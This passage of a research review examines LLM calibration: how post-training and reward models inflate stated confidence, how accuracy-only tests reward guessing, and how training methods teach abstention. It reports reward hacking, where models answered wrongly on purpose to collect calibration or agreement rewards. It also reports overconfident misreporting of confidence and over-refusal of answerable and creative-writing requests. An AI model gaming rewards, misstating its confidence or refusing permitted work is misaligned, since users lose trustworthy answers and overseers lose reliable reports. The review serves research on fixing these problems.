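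| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated. On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the calibration error and the chat format added another 2.7, about a sixth of the total increase. The chat format's share varied considerably between models. It accounts for roughly half of a fairly small increase in the two Llama models and almost none of a large one in Qwen3 4B.

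An increase like this can happen without any loss of information. Suppose post-training only sharpens the probabilities, for example by squaring and rescaling them. On a question with two options, a confidence of 60% becomes 69%, and a confidence of 80% becomes 94%. Both numbers are now too high, but their order is unchanged.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models about their confidence directly. They proposed each of the four options in turn, so three out of four proposed answers were wrong, and measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven labels from "very low" to "very high". These are the calibration errors averaged over the six models:

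| Measure of confidence | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal label | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training made all three worse, although the base models were already bad at putting their confidence into numbers or words. After post-training, the stated percentages were not much better than a fixed reply of "90%" to every option, which would have an error of 0.65.

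### Ownership bias

Users usually ask an assistant how sure it is of an answer it has just given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that this arrangement itself inflates the assistant's confidence. They gave the six post-trained models the same questions and proposed answers, placing the answer in the Assistant's turn in one version and in the user's turn in the other. The models were more confident in the answers that appeared to be their own, an effect the researchers call *ownership bias*.

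| Measure of confidence | Average extra confidence, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Verbal label | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The size of the bias varied widely. With verbal labels, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and under 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B. The bias also appeared, though it was usually weaker, on mathematics problems, questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options.

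Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users, should have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in that answer. That would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but in the main experiment the researchers wrote in all four options as the Assistant's answers, including three wrong ones.

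Some of the difference may come from the wording, since one prompt asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct and the other asked about "the answer". The researchers didn't run this comparison on base models, so they can't say how much of the bias post-training created.

The bias was strongest for a group of wrong answers in which the models' confidence was close to zero when the answers came from the user, but as high as 60% when they came from the Assistant. Because this brings the ratings of wrong answers closer to those of right ones, it can make stated confidence less informative as well as higher. Yet the low ratings for the user's version show that, at least for this group, the models still had grounds for doubt after post-training. The confidence they reported depended on whose turn the answer was in.

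### Why calibration error cannot decide between the hypotheses

The evidence so far consists almost entirely of calibration errors, which mix the general level of confidence with how informative it is. Returning to the model that gets half its answers right, suppose that it first gives ratings of 70% and 30%, and that these match its accuracy. Here are three things that could happen to it:

| Ratings the model gives | Calibration error | Brier score | ROC area |
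|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or 30%, as before | 0 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 90% or 50%, each 20 points higher | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 70% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Raising every rating by 20 points leaves the ratings as informative as before, while rating every answer 70% makes them useless, yet both produce the same calibration error. The Brier score doesn't reliably separate informative ratings from uninformative ones either, since it is 0.25 both for the raised ratings and for a rating of 50% on every answer.

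Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the ROC area less useful than calibration for people who rely on a model, because it doesn't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But the ROC area is more useful for deciding what post-training does to self-knowledge, because it measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The comparison of six model pairs reports calibration errors, Brier scores and average confidence, but no ROC areas. It shows convincingly that post-training inflates confidence, but not whether post-training also weakens that separation.

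### Llama 3 with and without post-training

In March 2026, Cacioli reported results for the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 5,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives these results, with confidence measured by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 42.8% | 54.3% |
| ROC area | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| M-ratio | 1.048 | 0.983 |

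The ROC area hardly changed. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, the area and *d′* are related by

$$\text{area} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a value. The two areas then correspond to a *d′* of about 1.42 and 1.39, a drop of 0.03, compared with 0.73 in the example of a damaged signal. The M-ratio, which measures efficiency, fell slightly, but the 95% intervals for the two models overlap widely, and on open questions like these the ratio tends to be near 1 for any model.

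On science and technology questions, the M-ratio was 1.20 for the base model and 0.79 for the post-trained one. Cacioli suggested that training on human feedback might particularly harm self-monitoring in technical subjects. But this was an exploratory analysis of 634 questions, and the post-trained model had a slightly higher ratio in the other three subject areas. Liu and colleagues cite the result in their survey but conclude that the effect of post-training on metacognition is not yet well established.

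The comparison is evidence against serious damage to the signal, but it covers only one pair of small models and depends on the automatic marking that rejected many correct answers. Because it concerns the probabilities of answers, it also doesn't show whether the post-trained Llama would have reported its confidence accurately or how readily it would have declined to answer.

Some of the evidence on name recognition supports the same conclusion. Ferrando and colleagues used a dictionary from Gemma 2's base model to find directions that still influenced refusals in the chat model.

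### Reward models that prefer confidence

If the signal mostly survives, something else must be inflating what models say. One candidate is the way developers turn people's preferences into rewards. People compare pairs of replies to the same request, and a separate network, the *reward model*, learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices. Its training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

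where *R* is the score, *x* is the request, *y<sub>c</sub>* is the reply people chose, *y<sub>r</sub>* is the one they rejected, and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to earn high scores. Nothing in the formula checks whether the confidence in a reply is justified, and the data people use to train reward models seldom include stated confidence at all.

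Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects the scores reward models give to replies. To good and bad replies from a standard dataset, they added a confidence rating drawn at random from 7 to 10 (high) or from 0 to 3 (low). When two replies were identical except for the rating, the reward models consistently scored the more confident one higher, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply had the low rating and the worse one had the high rating, the reward models scored the worse reply higher much more often than they did without ratings.

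Training an assistant on such scores rewards it for sounding sure. Leng and colleagues compared two assistants with their versions from before preference training, asking each to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 10. The earlier versions gave a wide range of ratings, while the later ones mostly gave ratings near 10.

Leng and colleagues also trained models, starting from versions already trained on sample conversations. They describe ordinary preference training as harmful to calibration, but their results are less clear. They tested Llama 3 8B on six sets of questions with two ways of prompting. Calibration error fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, while the area under the ROC curve rose in six and fell in six. When Mistral 7B answered without written reasoning, its calibration error rose on five of the six sets, mostly by very little.

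A second training run is more revealing because a quarter of its single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence, so the biased reward model scored the ratings directly. The table shows the results for Llama on SciQ, a set of school science questions, when it answered without written reasoning.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | Calibration error | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 87.3% | 0.093 | 0.607 |
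| After training without requests for confidence | 91.1% | 0.068 | 0.651 |
| After training with requests for confidence | 90.4% | 0.096 | 0.505 |

When the model was asked for its confidence, the ROC area fell almost to chance, while the calibration error barely changed. The error of 0.096 is the gap between 90.4% accuracy and 100% confidence, which implies that its stated confidence was 100% nearly every time. This kind of training lowered the ROC area in eleven of the twelve Llama comparisons.

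This is the clearest case here of a reward making a model's statements less informative. Leng and colleagues didn't look for an internal signal, so their result doesn't show that the reward weakened one. If training inflates confidence enough, the model will give every answer the top rating, and its ratings will no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, even if its internal activity still does.

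### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame a different incentive, the way tests are scored. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A wrong answer therefore scores the same as "I don't know", so by the earlier threshold rule every guess is worth making.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests, covering graduate-level science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Another language model grades some of the tests and may occasionally mark a plausible bluff as correct.

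Suppose two models both know the answers to 60% of the questions on a test. One declines to answer the rest, and the other guesses and gets a quarter of its guesses right. The guesser scores 70% and the honest model 60%, although the guesser also gives false answers to 30% of the questions. A developer who picks the version with the best score will pick the guesser. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests can't outweigh this incentive while most prominent tests reward guessing.

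Their argument concerns the incentives that tests create and doesn't establish how far any particular company trains its models towards test scores. It also predicts a narrower harm than Leng and colleagues' experiments show. A biased reward model rewards *sounding* sure, so it changes how confident the model says it is. Accuracy-only marking rewards answering and ignores stated confidence, so it should make the model answer when it is less confident, without changing its confidence ratings. It gives the model no incentive either to keep its self-assessment accurate or to distort it.

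The problem comes from measures that stand in for helpfulness, such as a preference score or the percentage of right answers, and that count a justified refusal as a failure. These measures don't quite capture what people mean by helpfulness, because "I don't know" may serve a user with a medical question better than a confident guess.

### Reasoning training

Many recent models are also rewarded in training for reaching correct answers after long written reasoning. This might help self-knowledge, since a model that works through a problem has more to go on when it judges the result, but there is little evidence that it does. Liu and colleagues review work by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved performance but made models worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Training small models to copy the reasoning of large ones had the same drawback. The tasks all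 involved manipulating digits, however, so the result may not hold for factual questions.

The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery includes two relevant comparisons, which point in opposite directions. Cacioli found that Qwen 80B Instruct withdrew wrong answers 29.5 points more often than right ones. For Qwen 80B Think, the reasoning version of the same size, the difference was 1.5 points, and the model kept at least 95% of its answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, withdrew nearly all its answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which did not reason at length, kept 97.8% of its answers on the task designed to test calibration.

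The reasoning model withdrew fewer answers than its counterpart in one family and far more in the other. Both pairs probably differ in more than their reasoning training, and when a model keeps or withdraws nearly all its answers, it is hard to tell how good its monitoring is. These results show that post-training can move the threshold a long way in either direction, but they provide much less evidence about its effect on the signal.

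### Training that teaches models to abstain

Models also learn to decline questions during post-training. Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised for not knowing Michael Batkin when speaking as the Assistant, but named a sport for him when continuing a text. In this case, post-training seems to have connected an internal signal to what the model says. The result depends on how the post-training is done, since the Polish models that answered confidently about invented athletes were also assistants, as was the Gemma model that often refused.

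All twenty models in Cacioli's battery were assistants, including the eight that withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. For one of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 52 points on the calibration task and 56 points on social reasoning. In the GPT-5.4 family, the difference on the calibration task grew with model size, from 17 to 22 to 28 points. It shrank with size among three Qwen models, from 30 to 22 to 11 points, and was about the same in all three Gemma models. These results show that post-training doesn't always leave a model unable to act on its self-assessment, but they don't show whether the models' base versions would have done better.

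The same battery shows the limits of this ability. Six items were deliberately misleading, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, yet kept and bet on every answer. No model scored above 75% on eight items about the boundaries of its own knowledge.

### How far the human parallel holds

Accuracy-only marking closely resembles the test in which Koriat and Goldsmith required students to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student who bluffs in an exam. That comparison holds only if models, like students, can answer more readily without losing self-knowledge. The small change in Llama 3's ROC area is consistent with this.

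The parallel is weaker for stated confidence. Koriat and Goldsmith paid students for their answers but never for their confidence ratings, so the students had no reason to distort the ratings. A language model's rating is part of its text output, so a reward can shape it, much as it would if a student earned marks for claiming to be certain. In Leng and colleagues' second training run, the reward did shape the ratings, and they became almost worthless.

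Kalai and colleagues also mention that people learn not only from exams but from daily life, where someone who makes up birthdays is soon embarrassed. Models have had little equivalent experience, because developers judge them mostly with exam-like tests that reward guessing.

Zaragoza's witnesses are the more worrying comparison because approval changed what they remembered, not just what they were willing to say. Like the interviewer, a biased reward model favors confident answers whether or not they are true. But the witnesses came to believe specific details they had made up, and none of the post-training studies tested for an equivalent in models. Those studies measured confidence across thousands of questions, most of which the model never answered during training. A researcher could test for false memories by rewarding a model for inventing facts about a made-up person, then checking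 whether its hidden states had come to represent that name as a known one.

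## Ways to strengthen a model's self-knowledge

If rewarding a model for sounding sure can make its stated confidence worthless, rewarding it for accurate confidence might make that confidence useful. Researchers have tried this and several other kinds of training. A method that reduces false answers may have sharpened the model's internal signal, made its statements reflect that signal better, or only raised the confidence it needs before answering. As with post-training in general, only probing the model before and after training could show whether the signal improved, and few studies have done this.

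Changing the prompt can also help, for example by presenting a model's answer as the user's, but most recent methods change the model's weights.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, after each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

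$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore scores highest on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that this answer is right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two articles. In two-thirds of cases they removed one or both articles from the prompt, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other question sets.

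| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | ROC area | Calibration error, other sets | ROC area, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's ratings contained no information about which answers were right. Adding the penalty made them informative with almost no loss of accuracy, though the model remained overconfident on unfamiliar question sets. When the model trained without the penalty was asked to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

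The change seems to be mainly in what the model says. The token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers already separated right from wrong with an area under the curve of 0.72, slightly better than the new ratings. However, a linear probe of the ordinary model's final layer reached only 0.55, so the information was not equally easy to read from every source.

The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, the expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is as high at *p* = 0 as at *p* = 1, so a model can earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B with only the Brier penalty in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their question sets.

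They also kept the reward for correctness but doubled the penalty. The expected reward is then *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 1/2, so the model gains by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. On questions like those Damani and colleagues used, a model trained this way gave 16% fewer right answers to easy questions than a model trained only for correctness, and 54% fewer to hard ones. Models trained with such rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, including to questions they could have answered, though a user might welcome that reply. A bad incentive doesn't always take effect. The doubled penalty destroyed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but did little harm on another.

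Rewards for accurate confidence are closely related to the answering threshold. Suppose that at a threshold *t*, a right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and not answering scores 0. A model with confidence *q* answers whenever *t* is below *q*. Averaged over all thresholds, it scores *q* − *q*²/2 if it is right and −*q*²/2 if it is wrong. Each amount is half of Damani and colleagues' reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward of this form by averaging over thresholds. Users of a model trained this way can choose a threshold to suit the task and ignore answers with lower confidence.

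Other methods apply the same penalty differently. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses ordinary fine-tuning to shift a model's probabilities towards the confidence value closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning.

### Evolving a model that reports what it knows

Park and colleagues trained models to say whether they know an answer before they give one. Their method, an *evolution strategy*, tries out random changes to a model and keeps what works:

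1. Make 32 copies of the model and add small random changes to every weight in each copy.
2. Ask each copy 256 trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether it knows the answers.
3. Score each pair of replies and average the scores for each copy.
4. Update the original model by moving it towards the changes in high-scoring copies and away from those in low-scoring ones.
5. Repeat this 750 times.

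If θ is the list of the model's weights, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where *N* is the number of copies, ε<sub>*i*</sub> is the random change in copy *i*, *F̂<sub>i</sub>* is that copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the size of the step. The scores come from this table:

| | "Yes, I know" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
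| **Right answer** | 2 | 1 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0 | 1 |

If the model has a chance *p* of answering correctly, "Yes" earns 2*p* on average and "No" always earns 1. The best reply is therefore "Yes" when *p* is above 1/2, and the model never gains by getting a question wrong on purpose.

A reward for agreement alone would give 1 point when the model says "Yes" and answers correctly, or says "No" and answers wrongly. "No" would earn 1 − *p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right, so a model could collect the full reward every time by answering wrongly and claiming ignorance. When Park and colleagues tried this reward on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model replied "I don't know" to every question. Smaller steps prevented the collapse, but accuracy fell from 43% to 36%.

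The results for three Qwen2.5 models with the full reward table are below. The percentages are calculated from the accuracy and error rates that Park and colleagues report.

| Model | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Type 2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 1.5B, after | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |
| 3B, before | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| 3B, after | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| 7B, before | 48% | 24% | 0.64 |
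| 7B, after | 81% | 47% | 0.94 |

The smallest model gives the clearest evidence. Its false claims to know fell by half while its true ones stayed the same, which a change of threshold can't explain. The 7B model's replies became more informative, but it also said "Yes" more readily and claimed to know the answers to nearly half of the questions it got wrong. The 3B model's gain is harder to interpret because its accuracy rose from 36% to 51%. Before training it was less accurate than the 1.5B model, so it was probably failing to give answers it knew.

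Part of the improvement came from using information the models already had. The untrained 1.5B model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave an ROC area of 0.67, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.63 under the bell-curve formula, but its actual replies reached only 0.20. Training raised the area to 0.75, so it also made the probabilities more informative, either by drawing on other information in the hidden states or by sharpening the existing signal. Park and colleagues didn't probe the hidden states to find out which.

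Park and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3B model for calibration, which cut its calibration error from 73% to 2% but raised *d′* only from 0.29 to 0.41. With GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, *d′* reached 0.87, so an evolution strategy isn't essential. On the 1.5B model, however, GRPO took about four times as much computation.

The benefit carried over to other sets of factual questions and, more weakly, to school science, where the 3B model's *d′* rose from 0.25 to 0.39. All seven models that Park and colleagues trained this way, including two with 14 billion parameters, ended with a *d′* between 0.88 and 1.02 on trivia. Qwen2.5 14B had started at 0.90 and gained only 0.05. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.95 without this training, so the method may mainly bring weaker models up to the level stronger ones already reach.

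### A test with fictional facts

A model trained this way might still judge whether it knows an answer by how familiar the subject looks. To control for this, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of the questions and answers in FictionalQA, a set about invented events, and then applied their method using only ordinary trivia. Nothing in pre-training could have indicated which of the fictional answers the model would know. Its *d′* on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. Park and colleagues conclude that the model consults its internal state.

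Their figures support this less strongly than the rise in *d′* suggests. After training, the model's reports matched its results on 48.97% of the questions, and replying "No" every time would have scored 48.91%. Together with a *d′* of 0.65, these scores imply that the model replied "Yes" to only about one question in a thousand, so the *d′* depends on very few replies. A graded measure of confidence would be more convincing, but they report none for this test.

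The model had also seen half of the questions while learning the facts. Its accuracy suggests that it mostly knew the answers to that half, so it could have judged what it knew by whether it recognised the question, as people did with arithmetic problems they had practised. Schunn and colleagues tested for this in people by showing them problems while giving them little chance to learn the answers. A similar test for a model would train it on some fictional questions without their answers.

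Park and colleagues could not run the test on models trained with standard reinforcement learning, because that training erased the fictional facts.

### Feedback on the model's own predictions

A model can also learn to state its internal uncertainty faithfully, whether or not its answers are true. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that uncertainty from how consistent a model's answers are over several attempts.

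During training, the model writes several replies to each question and gives a confidence score for every sentence. A reply's faithfulness *F* is the share of its sentences whose score is close to the model's consistency. The model then predicts this share, and the researchers calculate how good the prediction *F̂* was:

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give replies that do better than its other replies to the same question. If a reply is more faithful than average, metacognitive feedback multiplies its advantage over the average by 1 + *Z*. Among faithful replies, training therefore favours those whose faithfulness the model predicted well. Rewarding correctness and calibration separately helps preserve accuracy.

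The researchers trained the models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten question sets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the Brier score compares a model's consistency, not its stated confidence, with its accuracy.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
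| with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

In Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning improved faithfulness on the kind of question used for training but reduced it on several others. With metacognitive feedback, faithfulness improved on all ten sets. Both models were more accurate after training. In Llama, however, the feedback gave a worse Brier score than ordinary reinforcement learning, meaning the model's consistency was a poorer guide to whether it was right.

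This method works on the link between the signal and what the model says. A faithful model can still be confidently wrong, so a high score doesn't show that the model knows more about its own errors. Even when a prediction is off by 0.3, *Z* is 0.91 and the multiplier nearly doubles the lead. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving faithfulness more weight rather than from rewarding good predictions.

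### Building abstention into a single layer

If a model's hidden states already distinguish questions it can answer from questions it can't, developers can train it to act on that difference. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) at Meta developed a method for this called CASAL. It builds the effect of steering permanently into the model's weights, so steering no longer has to run every time someone uses the model.

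They first sample ten answers to each question. The question counts as known if at least seven are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong, and they discard the rest. They then take the hidden state *a* at the end of the question in one layer and find the average for each group. For an unknown question, the target is

$$t = a + \beta\,(\bar a_{\text{unknown}} - \bar a_{\text{known}})$$

where β sets the strength of the push. Known questions get a push in the opposite direction. Finally, they train part of that one layer to produce the shifted states by itself.

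The table shows results on questions from sources or groups that the training left out.

| | Unknown questions answered | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| PopQA, after | 23% | 19% | 84% |
| TriviaQA, before | 51% | 8% | 96% |
| TriviaQA, after | 32% | 12% | 90% |

On PopQA, the model answered far fewer unknown questions but almost as many known ones, so its threshold for answering didn't simply rise. On TriviaQA, the change was smaller and looks partly like a higher threshold. Discarding the questions that the model sometimes got right makes the task easier, because those are the hardest to judge. Yang and colleagues also report that fabrication fell from 51% to 12% on a different question set, but the first figure, 50.74%, matches the TriviaQA figure exactly and may be a copying error.

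As the hidden states for known and unknown questions moved further apart during CASAL training, the model fabricated less. This is the most direct evidence that the internal signal changed. But the training is designed to push the two groups apart, and a single layer can only amplify differences that earlier layers pass to it. CASAL probably makes existing information more influential without adding to it.

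Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reduced fabrication on PopQA by almost as much as CASAL did. CASAL's main advantage is that it needed only about 640 examples to match what the other methods achieved with 12,800.

### Training only on what the model already knows

Fine-tuning on sample conversations can encourage fabrication. If a sample answer contains facts that the base model never learned, fine-tuning teaches the model to state facts it doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy called Recall Rewrite, which removes those unlearned facts from the sample answers.

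A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each sample answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the sample answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. For Qwen3 4B, about 79% of the factual claims remained.

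Becker and colleagues then asked the model for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused 4 times, and Wikipedia supported 36% of the claims in its other replies. With Recall Rewrite, it refused 252 times, and Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims. Based on these percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. Almost all the refusals were about people for whom the ordinary version had invented facts.

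To test whether unknown claims were responsible, the researchers varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. The model refused 214 biographies after training on known claims alone, 13 after an equal mixture, and 4 after unknown claims alone. The content of the sample answers can therefore teach a model when to answer, even if the number of sample refusals stays the same. The experiment did not control for the number of claims per answer, which also differed somewhat among the three versions.

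Results on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions suggest that Recall Rewrite mainly raises the threshold. The percentages and *d′* values here are calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report. The *d′* value measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of question.

| Why the questions are unanswerable | Unanswerable refused, ordinary → rewrite | Answerable refused, ordinary → rewrite | d′, ordinary → rewrite |
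|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% | 1.04 → 1.05 |
| Nouns replaced with invented ones | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% | 0.72 → 0.88 |
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% | 1.37 → 1.12 |

The model refused more questions of both kinds, while *d′* rose in one set, fell in another and stayed the same in the third. A higher threshold can still help, as the biographies show, because the model could already partly tell the two kinds apart.

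### What abstention costs

Every method that makes a model abstain risks making it withhold correct answers, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students did when the penalty for errors rose. After Recall Rewrite, Qwen3 4B refused nearly half of the answerable questions in one set. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing. When Yang and colleagues applied CASAL to a model that answers questions about photographs of food, its refusal rate on questions it knew the answers to rose from 14% to 25%.

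Frequent refusals are likely to affect answers about obscure subjects most. A model that often refuses to describe little-known people will invent less about them, but it may also withhold the few facts it has. A short, partial answer would be more useful if the model can identify which facts to keep.

The loss of information isn't inevitable. Becker and colleagues also compared published versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of post-training. The model refused to write 9 of the same 500 biographies after fine-tuning and 229 after preference training and reinforcement learning, while the share of its claims that were supported rose from 31% to 52%. The total number of supported claims did not fall (4,638 before and 4,860 after), because the model made more of them in the biographies it did write.

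Most of the evidence comes from questions that can be answered in a few words. Park et al. and Yang et al. tested their methods on such questions, where the model has to decide only once whether it knows the answer. In a biography it has to decide for every claim, and a model that recognises the person may still invent a date. Recall Rewrite was tested on long answers, but much of its improvement came from refusing to write some biographies at all.

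The studies are also limited by the size of their models. Park and colleagues' largest models had 14 billion parameters, and the other studies mostly used models with eight billion or fewer. Larger models may have less to gain if their statements already reflect more of what they know, as the small improvement in Qwen2.5 14B suggests. They may also be better at exploiting a badly designed reward, so the deliberate wrong answers in Tan and colleagues' experiments are a particular concern when applying these methods to larger models.
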